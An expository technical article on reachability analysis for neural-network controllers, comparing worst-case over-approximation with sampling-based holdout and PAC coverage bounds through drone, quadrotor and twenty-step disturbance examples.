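# Worst-Case and Random Uncertainty in Sampling-Based Reachability of Learned Controllers

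## Two kinds of uncertainty and what each lets an analysis conclude

Reachability analysis is a branch of control theory that studies which states a dynamical system can enter, given where it may start and what may disturb it. Engineers use it to check safety. For example, if a drone doesn't touch the ground in any of its reachable states, it cannot crash under the stated conditions. The subject is older than machine learning, but engineers now also apply it to learned controllers, which are control rules, usually neural networks, produced by training rather than designed by hand. Nobody can confirm that such a network is safe by reading its weights, so the evidence has to come from the behavior of the whole system.

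Take a drone that holds its height in gusty wind. Its state x consists of two numbers, height and vertical speed. Ten times a second the learned controller π receives the state and sets the thrust, the wind adds an acceleration w, and the drone moves to a new state. In symbols,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)),

where f stands for the physics. The thrust changes the state, and the changed state is the controller's next input. Controller and physical system together, each acting on the other at every step, form the closed loop.

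Two sets complete the description. The initial set X₀ holds the states in which a run may begin, say heights between 1.4 and 1.6 metres at zero speed. The disturbance set W holds the values that w may take in any one step, say all accelerations between −2 and 2 metres per second squared. A run of T steps then has one initial state and one disturbance sequence, w = (w(0), …, w(T−1)). The sequence matters as a whole. A downdraught of 2 metres per second squared that blows for a full second, with no response from the controller, costs the drone a metre of height; the same downdraught in the first tenth of that second costs it about 19 centimetres. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop enters in some run of at most T steps, for some initial state in X₀ and some sequence with all its values in W. (Some authors keep the term for the states at one fixed time and speak of a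 reachable tube when they mean all times together.)

An analyst can model uncertainty about the wind in two ways. Under nondeterministic uncertainty, the analyst knows that w(t) lies in W but assigns no probabilities to its values. Under stochastic uncertainty, a probability distribution describes w, so some gusts are more likely than others. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of his textbook on robot planning, sums up the first model as "I have no idea what nature will do". The second requires much more: enough data from many trials to estimate the distribution reliably, and grounds to assume that nature will keep behaving the same way.

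Neither model is best for every problem. In a later section, *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (2020), LaValle imagines a friend who offers either one euro in cash or a cheque for 1000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. Under worst-case reasoning, the euro is the better choice because the cheque might bounce. Some noise also has no worst case: a Gaussian gust can have any size, so the set of states reachable under all possible gusts is typically the entire state space. In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024) therefore look for sets that a run stays in with high probability.

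### The two claims

The goal of an analysis under nondeterministic uncertainty is a worst-case claim, which holds for every initial state and every disturbance sequence in the stated sets. The goal of an analysis by simulation is a coverage claim, which is that a new run drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones stays in the estimated set with at least a stated probability. Below, R̄ is a set computed by a worst-case method, R̂ is a set estimated from samples, W^T is the set of all sequences of T values from W, and μ is the sampling distribution, from which the analyst draws initial states and disturbance sequences.

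| | Worst-case claim | Coverage claim |
|---|---|---|
| In symbols | ∀ x₀ ∈ X₀, ∀ w ∈ W^T: the run stays in R̄ | Pr_samples[ Pr_(x₀,w)∼μ( the run stays in R̂ ) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − β |
| Initial state | for every one in X₀ | for one new draw from μ |
| Disturbance sequence | for every one with values in W | for one new draw from μ |
| Samples | none | with probability at least 1 − β over the batch drawn |
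| Runs that may leave the set | none | a share of at most ε, as μ measures it |

The worst-case claim has universal quantifiers over winds and starting heights and involves no probability. The coverage claim replaces these quantifiers with two probabilities, one inside the other. The inner one is the probability that a new run from μ stays in the estimated set. The probability that the run leaves the set is called the violation probability, and ε is the bound on it. The outer probability is needed because some batches of samples are unrepresentative. It is the confidence 1 − β, the probability of drawing a batch for which this bound holds.

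An analysis needs the outer layer as well as a single coverage number, because the analyst computes a reachable set once, from one calibration batch, and needs a statement about that set. Ordinary conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from calibration data, guarantees 95% coverage only on average over all the calibration batches one might have drawn. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with 100 calibration samples, the actual coverage falls below 95% in 43.6% of batches.

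A worst-case claim implies a coverage claim with ε = 0 for every distribution on the same sets. The converse does not hold, because a coverage claim allows runs to leave the set and go anywhere, as long as μ gives them little probability.

### How a sound method computes its set

Exact reachable sets cannot be computed for general systems. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network and without a limit on the number of steps, whether a closed loop reaches a given target. They built a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a very simple model of a computer. The physical system in their proof just returns the network's output as the new state, so the loop runs the machine's program. A procedure that decided reachability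 would therefore also decide whether any program halts. With a fixed number of steps, reachability becomes decidable for systems made of linear pieces, but it is NP-complete even for a single pass through a network with the common ReLU activation.

Sound methods compute an over-approximation, a set that provably contains the whole reachable set, by propagating sets of states rather than single states through the loop. For the drone, such a method starts with a box around X₀ and bounds the thrust that the network can output anywhere in that box. It then uses bounds on f to propagate the box, the range of thrusts and the disturbance set W together, draws a new box around the result, and repeats. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this with upper and lower bounds on each nonlinear function and an optimisation problem that covers network and dynamics together.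 *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between certified bounds on the network and Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, for the motion between control updates. Each approximation can only enlarge the set, so if the final set stays clear of the ground, every run does too.

The outward roundings also accumulate, because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set. In a one-dimensional example, the state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. Every state moves halfway to zero at each step, so after ten steps the true set lies within a thousandth of zero. A crude method first bounds u between −½ and ½, then adds the two intervals and gets −1.5 to 1.5, because it has lost the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive. After ten steps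 its interval runs from about −58 to 58, which is sound but too wide to be useful. Treating two steps in one computation, as FABRIC does, keeps more of the connection between state and control, but makes each problem larger. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also describes the extreme case of treating all steps at once. When the computed set does overlap the ground, the result is inconclusive, since the overlap may consist entirely of states that no run enters.

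### How a sampling method tests its set

A sampling method needs only a simulator. The analyst draws N initial states and disturbance sequences from μ, simulates the runs, and fits a small set, such as an ellipsoid or a box, around the states they visit. Those runs cannot serve as evidence for the set, because it was fitted to contain them. The analyst therefore keeps the set fixed, draws M fresh runs from μ, and counts how many leave it. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, recommend this holdout method for any reachable-set estimate, whatever its shape or origin, and use it to obtain their guarantee for a simulated quadrotor.

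The arithmetic is short when none of the fresh runs leaves the set. Suppose the violation probability is in truth larger than ε. Each fresh run then stays inside with probability less than 1 − ε, and since the runs are independent, all M stay inside with probability less than (1 − ε)^M. The analyst wants this deceptive outcome to have probability at most β, and so requires

(1 − ε)^M ≤ β.

Solving for the smallest such ε gives ε = 1 − β^(1/M). Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), the condition certainly holds once e^(−εM) ≤ β, and that yields the handier bound

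ε ≤ ln(1/β) / M.

With M = 10,000 fresh runs and β = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is 13.8 and the bound ε on the violation probability is about 0.0014, or one run in 720. Reducing β to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of runs needed for the same ε. Dividing ε by ten takes ten times as many runs, and no finite M brings it to zero.

The same inequality appears in other methods. Huang and colleagues need at least 59 calibration runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, because 59 is the smallest whole number M for which 0.95^M is below 0.05. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues ran tests on the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system, with 3000 runs. Using 2990 for fitting and 10 for testing gave ε = 0.874 at β = 10⁻⁹, which matches 1 − β^(1/M) for ten test runs that all stay in the set. The logarithmic form gives 2.07 here, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. Splitting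 the runs evenly reduced ε to 0.018. If k fresh runs leave the set, ε is instead the largest violation probability for which the binomial probability of k or fewer escapes is at least β.

The derivation does not depend on the dimension of the state, the smoothness of f or the architecture of the network, and this generality is a major advantage of sampling. It does require the runs to be independent. Values within one run may depend on each other in any way, but each run counts only once in M, however many steps it has.

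Sampling can also refute the worst-case claim for the model. If a simulated run hits the ground, its initial state and disturbance sequence are a counterexample, however improbable they are under μ. Ten thousand runs that do not hit the ground support only the coverage claim.

### Where the distribution comes from

The drone problem as stated above gives two sets, X₀ and W, but no probability measure on either, so we cannot sample from them at random. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues define the reachable set using a set of initial states and a set of disturbance signals, then explicitly give each set a distribution before sampling. Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, do the same and add that the resulting estimate is in general neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. It is accurate with respect to the random variables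 the analyst used to compute it.

Devonport and Arcak's example comes from an earlier study, which asked whether a powered leg brace with a conventional controller brings its user safely from sitting to standing over a range of parameters that corresponds to a 5% variation in body weight. They sampled the parameters uniformly from that range and, with 1510 runs, obtained ellipsoids that contain at least 95% of the probability, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of an unrepresentative sample. The earlier study asked about a range of people, but this result is about a share of a uniform distribution over that range, and no survey of users had supplied that distribution.

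The choice of μ can decide whether a coverage claim is true. Suppose an estimated set for the drone is wrong for exactly the runs that start in the lowest centimetre of the initial set, between 1.40 and 1.41 metres. If μ is uniform over the 20 centimetres, the violation probability is 0.05. If μ is a bell curve centred on 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, cut off at the ends of the interval, the probability is about 0.0009. A claim with ε = 0.0014 is therefore false for the uniform distribution and true for the bell curve.

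Sometimes the real world determines the distribution. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) assumes that the initial state and disturbance follow unknown distributions, with noise that may be correlated in time, and uses independent draws. If those draws are recorded flights, the coverage claim applies to real flights as long as new flights resemble the recorded ones. With a simulator, the analyst chooses μ. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Staying on Spec* that the usual choice is the uniform distribution. LaValle accepts that one may assign it when there is no data, but calls conclusions based on it dangerous. A more cautious analyst can specify a family of distributions, called an ambiguity set, and require the probabilistic claim to hold for every distribution in it.

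Worst-case analysis can be read as implicitly assuming a distribution. LaValle grants that for virtually any decision problem, one can work backwards to a distribution under which the probabilistic rule makes the same choice as the worst-case rule. That distribution puts nearly all its weight on the harmful outcomes. It does not help much with reachability, because to sample from it the analyst would already have to know which disturbance sequences make this particular controller fail, and the purpose of the analysis is to find those sequences.

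A small ε also does not mean a small error in metres. The usual measure of that error is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either of two sets to the nearest point in the other. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows that converting probability into distance requires further assumptions about the initial set, the dynamics and μ.

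### The disturbance bound as an assumption

A worst-case claim needs no μ, but someone still has to choose W. Huang and colleagues note that in practice the bound on the noise comes from data or engineering judgement, and that the guarantee holds only if the bound covers every value that occurs. LaValle gives the example of a sonar that measures the distance to a wall. Its specifications suggest a limit on the error, but sometimes the sensor misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If W includes that error, the sensor may appear worthless in a worst-case analysis, but if W excludes it, the guaranteed performance may fail in practice.

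A disturbance set estimated from data can still miss later disturbances. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues drove a model ship across a laboratory pool in about 100 trials, recorded the extremes of each component of the disturbance, and took the box between those extremes as their disturbance set. In two of 60 later trials with waves, the disturbance fell outside the box. If the trials are comparable, a new one has about a one in fifty chance of exceeding the extremes of 100 earlier ones in any given component, so one or two such cases in 60 are to be expected. The researchers argue that a disturbance outside the box does not necessarily carry the ship outside its reachable set. That is a fair defense of a coverage claim, which is what they make, but a worst-case claim over the same box would assume that the disturbance always stays inside it, and that assumption failed in both trials.

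Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, explain that a wide bound on uncertainty shrinks the region in which the analysis permits the learned controller to act, while a narrow bound may mean that the guarantee does not apply to the real machine. They encountered the second problem in a quadrotor flight, after replacing an initial bound of ±1.5 metres per second squared on the unmodelled acceleration with one estimated from ten seconds of flight data. The new bound was too optimistic near the floor, and a supervising controller had to keep the quadrotor away from the ground until a later estimate, from twenty seconds of data, corrected the bound.

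In another experiment, the researchers fixed the disturbance bound at ±2 metres per second squared, which they considered ample, and let a lighter quadrotor learn to follow a slow up-and-down path near the floor. A safety controller from a worst-case analysis would take over at the edge of the region the analysis had found safe. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan that blew mainly sideways. Staying level in the airflow also disturbed the quadrotor's vertical motion in a way the model did not include. With the worst-case safety controller alone, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. When the researchers added an online check of measured disturbances against the assumed bound, the quadrotor backed out of the airflow and stayed clear of it for the rest of the flight.

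## A published quadrotor guarantee read clause by clause

Dietrich and colleagues applied the holdout method to a simulated quadrotor. They fitted a set to 1,000 runs, tested it on 2,000 new ones, and reported a violation probability of at most ε = 0.019 with β = 10⁻⁹. Each part of this claim limits what a reader may conclude.

The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six components: horizontal position x, altitude h, pitch angle θ, and the rates at which these three change. The equations are

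ẍ = u₁K sin θ,

ḧ = −g + u₁K cos θ,

θ̈ = −d₀θ − d₁θ̇ + n₀u₂,

where u₁ is the thrust, u₂ is the desired pitch angle, and the other letters are known constants. A run starts between 0.3 and 2 metres above the ground, within 1.7 metres of the origin, with a pitch of at most 15 degrees and a vertical speed of at most 1 metre per second up or down. Similar limits apply to the horizontal speed and the pitch rate. The thrust lies close to the value needed for hovering, and in level flight it can accelerate the quadrotor up or down by at most 0.95 metres per second squared. The desired pitch lies within 45 degrees of level.

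Both inputs stay constant throughout the five-second run, so eight numbers determine a run: six for the initial state and two for the inputs. Dietrich and colleagues drew all eight from uniform distributions. The system has no controller, and the inputs take the place of the disturbance. The method would work the same way with a learned controller, because it uses only each run's final state. *pacSTL* (2025) applies the same kind of test to a quadrotor under control.

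### From seven misses to 0.019

The estimated set is the region where a sum of three bell-shaped functions exceeds a threshold. An optimiser makes the bells as narrow as it can while keeping all 1,000 training end states inside. From then on the set stays fixed. Each test run either ends inside it or misses it, and the probability of a miss is the same unknown number V every time. The 2,000 test runs are therefore 2,000 tosses of a biased coin, and the number of misses has a binomial distribution. If the violation probability were e, the probability of k or fewer misses in M runs would be

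Bin(k, M, e) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (M choose j) eʲ (1 − e)^(M−j).

This probability falls as e grows, since a worse set rarely produces so few misses. The binomial tail inversion is the largest e for which it is still at least β. (The papers describe this in words as the probability of k "or more" misses, but the formula adds up k or fewer, which is what the proof needs.)

Dietrich and colleagues report ε but not the number of misses. Only seven misses give 0.019 to three decimals. The inversion then consists of trying candidate values of e.

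| Candidate violation probability e | Expected misses in 2,000 runs | Probability of seven or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 7 | 0.60 |
| 0.0100 | 20 | 0.00075 |
| 0.0188 | 38 | 10⁻⁹ |

The first candidate is the observed miss rate, and it fits the data well. A true miss rate of 1% would make the data surprising, but not enough to exclude that rate at this β. The probability of a test result this good drops below one in a billion only when the true miss rate is above 0.0188, which rounds to the published 0.019. If the test had produced no misses, the bound would have been 0.0103.

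Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves the bound in a few lines. The reported bound is below V only when the number of misses falls in the lowest tail of its distribution. Whatever V is, that tail has probability at most β, so the bound is too low in at most a share β of test batches. Langford adds that the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. An analyst with a simulator can arrange this.

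The proof also requires the set to be fixed before the test, and *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) sets the same condition for its own holdout bound. The quadrotor table departs slightly from this condition, because it lists nine ways of splitting 3,000 runs between training and testing, and 0.019 is the best of the nine results. A reader who picks the best row should multiply β by nine. This raises β to only nine in a billion, so the correction hardly matters, which is one practical reason for choosing such a small β.

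The paper compares this result with an older method, wait-and-judge, which Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, had tried on the same quadrotor. Wait-and-judge uses all N runs for fitting. The analyst then removes one run, fits the set again, checks whether it has changed, puts the run back and goes on to the next. A run whose removal changes the set is a support scenario. If there are s of them, then

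ε = 1 − (β / (N · (N choose s)))^(1/(N−s)).

When s is small, a few runs determine the set, and the rest serve almost as a test of it. With 1,000 quadrotor runs, 22 were support scenarios, which gave ε = 0.125. With 3,000 runs, ε fell to 0.051, but the computation took about 5.5 hours, most of it spent refitting. The holdout method took 35 to 50 seconds in total and gave ε = 0.019. Its set was about the same size, with a volume score of 27.74 against 27.80.

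The wait-and-judge bound is loose, which accounts for much of the difference. In a 2024 check of the set fitted to 1,000 runs, about four of 46,052 further runs (0.0077%) ended outside it, although the bound allowed 12.5%. Binomial tail inversion would turn four misses in 46,052 runs into ε ≈ 0.0007 at the same β. Wait-and-judge is still useful when runs are scarce, for instance when each one is a real flight, because it doesn't hold any back for testing.

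### The claim in full

The guarantee concerns the set fitted to the 1,000 training runs. If a new initial state is drawn uniformly from the box, and a thrust and a desired pitch are drawn uniformly from their intervals and held constant for five seconds, the probability that the state at the end of the fifth second lies outside the set is at most 0.019. This method produces a wrong bound for at most one in a billion batches of test runs.

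The claim doesn't cover where the quadrotor is after two seconds or after four. To cover the whole flight, the analyst has to count a run as a miss if it leaves the estimate at any time, which makes the test harder to pass. Dietrich and colleagues did this for a simple linear system with two states. Out of 1,500 test runs, 138 left the estimated tube at some moment, and ε was 0.144. *pacSTL* also reports tighter bounds for single times than for whole tubes. Adding up separate claims for single times doesn't help much, because fifty claims with ε = 0.019 each give a combined ε of 0.95.

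The claim also doesn't cover safety. The equations don't model the ground, so a run at the lowest thrust that starts level and at rest, one metre up, ends about eleven metres below ground. An estimated set is evidence of safety only if the analyst shows that it contains no unsafe state.

### Runs, volumes and initial states

The guarantee allows some runs to leave the set, and seven of the 2,000 test runs did. The field's language can suggest that none will. Devonport and Arcak promise a "probabilistic guarantee of correctness" in their abstract, and *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) offers a "certified formal statistical safety guarantee" that requires no knowledge of the distribution of initial states or disturbances. Both phrases are accurate if "probabilistic" and "statistical" are taken seriously. But even when a method doesn't require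 knowing the distribution, its guarantee holds only for new runs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

Another mistake is to think that the estimate covers 98.1% of the reachable set's volume. The wording in some papers leads to this reading. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes guarantees of this kind in terms of the "portion of the true reachable set captured". Devonport and Arcak similarly write that a higher probability indicates that an estimate "contains more of the reachable set". The wording in the 2024 paper is more careful where it refers to covering 87.47% of the "reachable set distribution", though the paper also uses "probabilistic volume".

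In the quadrotor example, the probability that an estimated set contains a run's final state is a poor measure of how much of the reachable set it covers. The highest altitude a run can end at is about 19 metres, which requires a start at the top of the box, a fast initial climb, nearly full thrust and almost no tilt. Under the uniform distributions, fewer than 1% of runs end above 14 metres, so an estimated set could leave out the top five metres completely and still satisfy ε = 0.019. Six-dimensional volume is an even worse measure here. The pitch equation damps any initial pitching motion by a factor of about 10¹⁵ within five seconds, so every run ends with a pitch rate of practically zero. The true reachable set is therefore almost perfectly flat in that direction and has practically no volume.

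The bound is an average over initial states as well as inputs, so it is a subtler mistake to tell an operator who knows the quadrotor's initial state that this flight will end in the set with probability 98.1%. Suppose the runs that miss the set are exactly those with an initial upward speed above 0.962 metres per second. These runs make up 1.9% of the uniform distribution, so the bound holds, but a flight that starts at 0.97 metres per second is certain to miss.

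A bound on the average implies a weaker bound on individual states. By Markov's inequality, if the average miss probability is at most 0.019, then at most 10% of initial states under μ have a miss probability of 0.19 or more. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses this step to split a joint bound into a share of states and a share of disturbances, whose product must equal the joint bound. For the quadrotor, concluding that 99% of initial states have a miss probability of at most 1% would require ε = 0.0001, which is 1/190 of the published value.

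In some systems, every state wrongly counted as safe is certain to fail. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, studied three simulated cars that steer by a learned controller to avoid each other. No disturbance acts on the cars, so each initial state either leads to a collision or does not. Lin and Bansal therefore describe ε as a bound on the fraction of the supposed safe set that is unsafe. Accepting a safety level of 99.974% instead of 99.999% let them enlarge the set's volume from 0.56 to 0.81, but the cars may be sure to collide from up to 0.026% of the initial states in it. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which also deals with neural controllers, explicitly allows for such a region. Its theorem holds for all states outside an exceptional set of probability at most ε, but its bound on the chance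 of reaching the goal safely assumes that the conditions hold inside that set too.

### Inputs that change during the run

The result covers only constant thrust, not thrust that varies within the uncertainty interval. Suppose the quadrotor starts level and at rest at one metre, with full thrust for 2.5 seconds and then the lowest thrust for another 2.5. It ends level and at rest at about seven metres. With constant inputs, no run from the initial box that ends level and with no vertical speed can end higher than 4.5 metres. A run reaches that height if it starts at the top of the box, rising at the highest speed the box allows, with a thrust that stops the climb at exactly five seconds.

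The 2,000 test runs provide no evidence about whether the seven-metre state lies in the estimated set, because none of them could have ended there. Constant inputs have since become part of the benchmark. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026), for example, uses the same quadrotor with constant thrust and constant desired pitch. To cover varying inputs, an analyst would have to draw whole input signals at random. Liu and colleagues point out that the probability of an end state then depends on how the analyst samples those signals, and that important regions may have very low probability.

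### Confidence and repeated use

In the quadrotor result, 1 − β = 0.999999999 is the probability that the batch of samples is representative, not the probability that a flight is safe. Devonport and Arcak, and again Dietrich and colleagues in 2024, speak of a "one in a billion" chance of failure, where failure means drawing an unrepresentative batch.

Changing only β shows the difference. With β = 0.05, the same seven misses give ε ≈ 0.0066. The bound differs only because the analyst's tolerance for an unlucky batch has changed; the set, the quadrotor and its true violation probability stay the same.

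Specialists have also confused the two layers. Training-conditional conformal prediction is a version of the method with two layers of probability. The analyst chooses an error level in advance, and the procedure returns a prediction set that reaches a stated coverage with a stated confidence. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found that three published works on the safety of autonomous systems, including Lin and Bansal's, had read this guarantee as a confidence interval for the probability of failure. Their counterexample has two calibration runs and a system that fails more often than the target rate. When both runs fail, the procedure returns the whole space as its prediction, which is always correct but uninformative. It reaches its coverage only in this case, which occurs often enough to meet the stated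 confidence. If one run fails and the other succeeds, it returns the safe region, whose coverage is too low.

Coppola and Mazo recommend classical binomial intervals such as Clopper and Pearson's, and binomial tail inversion is the one-sided form. Lin and Bansal's scenario method solves for ε in an inequality with the same binomial sum, so the holdout argument can also justify their ε for a set fixed in advance. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak repaired the conformal bound by making it hold for every possible count of misses at once, which makes it somewhat looser. On the Duffing oscillator with 1,500 test runs, the repaired bound averaged 0.0280 and the holdout bound 0.0226.

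Finally, the bound applies to a single run. If V is as high as 0.019, the probability of at least one miss in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.981¹⁰⁰, or about 0.85, and the probability of having had a miss passes one half at the 37th run. Even if V equals the observed miss rate of 0.0035, the probability over 100 runs is about 0.30. The confidence does not fall with the number of runs, since all 100 rely on the same bound. To show at the same β that the probability of any miss in 100 runs is below 1%, the analyst would need about 206,000 test runs with no misses.

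A hundred five-second runs total just over eight minutes of flight, and the calculation assumes that each run starts afresh from the initial box. In a continuous flight, the second five seconds start where the first ended, which may be tens of metres outside the box, and the claim doesn't apply there. A guarantee over many steps needs a set that the system can start from again. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) constructs a set where a system starting from any state inside it stays inside for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. The paper notes that for many systems such a set is very small or empty when ε and the allowed risk of a bad sample are small.

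### The case for two layers of probability

Dietrich and colleagues anticipate the objection that a probability within a probability is hard to interpret and weaker than what control theory usually provides. They call this reasonable, but answer that bounds of this form, known in learning theory as probably approximately correct, are generally recognised as the strongest possible with minimal assumptions about the random variable. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak make the same point for reachable sets learned from trajectories alone.

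The argument is sound for an analyst who has only a simulator. With finitely many random runs, neither ε nor β can be zero. Langford shows that the holdout bound fails in exactly a fraction β of batches unless the true error is very small, so within that limit the bound can hardly be improved. Dietrich and colleagues also argue that removing either layer requires extra knowledge of the dynamics and a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of states.

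The claim is therefore the best available under those assumptions, but whether it is good enough depends on the application. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the inner layer as undesirable in some safety-critical applications because it ensures that the constraints hold for most realisations, but not over the entire state space. Besides a simulator, the quadrotor analyst has the model's three equations and their known constants. A sound method could use these to bound the end states for every initial state and every thrust in the interval, whether or not the thrust is constant. The holdout method only simulates the equations.

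## Twenty bounded disturbances added up under three sampling distributions

The quadrotor is too complicated for a hand calculation, but a system of one line is not. Let

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0 and −1 ≤ w(t) ≤ 1,

and let it run for 20 steps. The final state x(20) is the sum of the 20 disturbances. It is largest when every disturbance is +1 and smallest when every one is −1, and a constant disturbance of c/20 takes the state to any value c in between. The reachable set is therefore exactly [−20, 20]. Interval propagation finds it with no slack, since the interval [−t, t] grows by one on each side at every step.

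An analyst could sample this system in three ways that keep every w(t) within [−1, 1]. The first is to draw each w(t) uniformly from that interval, independently of the others. The second is to set w(t) to −1 or +1 by a fair coin toss at each step. The third is to draw one value uniformly and hold it for the whole run, as Dietrich and colleagues did with the quadrotor's thrust.

| Disturbances | Standard deviation of x(20) | Central 99.9% interval | Probability of ending at 18 or above |
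|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, new at each step | 2.6 | ±8.3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| −1 or +1, new at each step | 4.5 | ±14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Uniform, held for the whole run | 11.5 | ±19.98 | 0.05 |

A uniform draw from [−1, 1] has variance 1/3. Variances of independent quantities add, so if each step uses a new draw, x(20) has variance 20/3 and standard deviation 2.58. Its distribution is close to normal, and a normal distribution has 99.9% of its probability within 3.29 standard deviations, or ±8.5 here. The true tails are slightly thinner, so the exact 99.9% interval is ±8.3.

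With coin tosses, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, and x(20) is always even. Of these sequences, 422 end at least 16 from zero, so ±14 contains 99.96% of the probability. The next smaller interval, ±12, contains 99.7%. With a held draw, x(20) is 20 times one number drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], so it is uniform on [−20, 20].

With enough test runs, the holdout method would certify each of these intervals at an ε slightly above 0.001. All three coverage claims would be correct for the same system and disturbance bound, but the narrowest interval, ±8.3, covers 42% of the reachable set, while the widest covers nearly all of it. If the disturbance actually stays constant at a uniformly drawn value during each run, 58% of runs end outside ±8.3.

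### A corner of a twenty-dimensional cube

The smallest probability in the table is the chance that x(20) is at least 18 under uniform sampling. Each disturbance can be written as w = 1 − 2v, where v is uniform between 0 and 1, so x(20) is 20 minus twice the sum of the v's. It is at least 18 exactly when the v's add up to at most 1, so the probability is the volume of that region inside the 20-dimensional unit cube.

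In two dimensions the region is a triangle that fills half the square, and in three it is a pyramid that fills a sixth of the cube. For twenty dimensions, we replace the v's with their running totals, p₁ = v₁, p₂ = v₁ + v₂ and so on. This shears the region without changing its volume, and the condition becomes 0 ≤ p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₂₀ ≤ 1. Twenty numbers between 0 and 1 can be in any of 20! orders, and each order takes up an equal part of the cube. The region is one of those parts, so its volume is 1/20!, or about 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹.

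*A Geometric Derivation of the Irwin-Hall Distribution* (Marengo, Farnsworth and Stefanic, 2017) uses this kind of geometry, together with inclusion-exclusion, to derive the full distribution of such a sum. The final state is 16 or above when the v's add up to at most 2. The nonnegative v's that meet this condition form a region of volume 2²⁰/20!, but the region extends outside the cube at 20 corners, each of volume 1/20!. Subtracting these corners leaves a volume of about 4.3 × 10⁻¹³.

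A simulator making a million independent uniform runs a second would need about 77,000 years, on average, to produce one that ends at 18 or above. With coin tosses, about one run in 50,000 ends there, because only 21 sequences add up to at least 18, namely the one with no −1 and the twenty with a single −1. With a held draw, the frequency is one run in 20, because any draw of at least 90% of the limit is enough.

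### What a uniform distribution adds to an interval

In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asked a mailing list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of A and B if A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known. About two thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the end points and answered that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, usually with uniform draws. Those draws give the same range but make values near its ends much less likely than values in the middle, and Ferson finds nothing in the question to justify that.

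The effect is far stronger with 20 inputs. If a flat distribution represented ignorance about each disturbance, the narrow bell curve for x(20) would represent considerable knowledge about their sum, even though no one has learned anything new. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) explain in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* that if the input set has no specified internal structure, interval analysis gives an output set with none.

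Faes, Sofi and Valdebenito (2025), in *Avoiding two common pitfalls in uncertainty propagation*, accept that an interval can mean either the bounds alone or the set of all distributions within those bounds. That set includes both the uniform distribution and a distribution with all its weight on +1. Whatever the case for uniform sampling in robust control, choosing it adds the assumption that all values are equally likely. Kreinovich, Beck and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo-Type Techniques for Processing Interval Uncertainty, and Their Engineering Applications*, object on practical grounds that it would be a disaster to design a building that withstands random loads but collapses under a rare combination that the rules allow.

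One could use random draws only to search for the end points, ignoring how often each value comes up. Helton and colleagues mention sampling as a way to approximate an interval analysis. Faes and colleagues object that the sampled extremes approach the true ones from inside, and slowly when there are many inputs. In their test on a standard function of 20 variables with many local minima, the estimated maximum was still about 10% too low after 100 million samples, while a general-purpose optimiser found the bounds with about 15,000. The shortfall is larger for the plain sum, where the largest of 100 million independent uniform runs typically ends between 13 and 14, about a third below the maximum of 20 that anyone can find by setting every disturbance to +1.

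### Independence between steps

The new uniform draws and the held draw give every single w(t) the same distribution and differ only in how the steps depend on each other. Holding the draw raises the probability of ending at 18 or above from 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 0.05. Ferson shows that dependence matters even with two inputs. In one of his examples, a simulation with independent draws gives a 6.5% probability that a product exceeds 14. If the analyst knows the distributions of the two inputs but not how the inputs depend on each other, the probability could be anything from zero to 25%.

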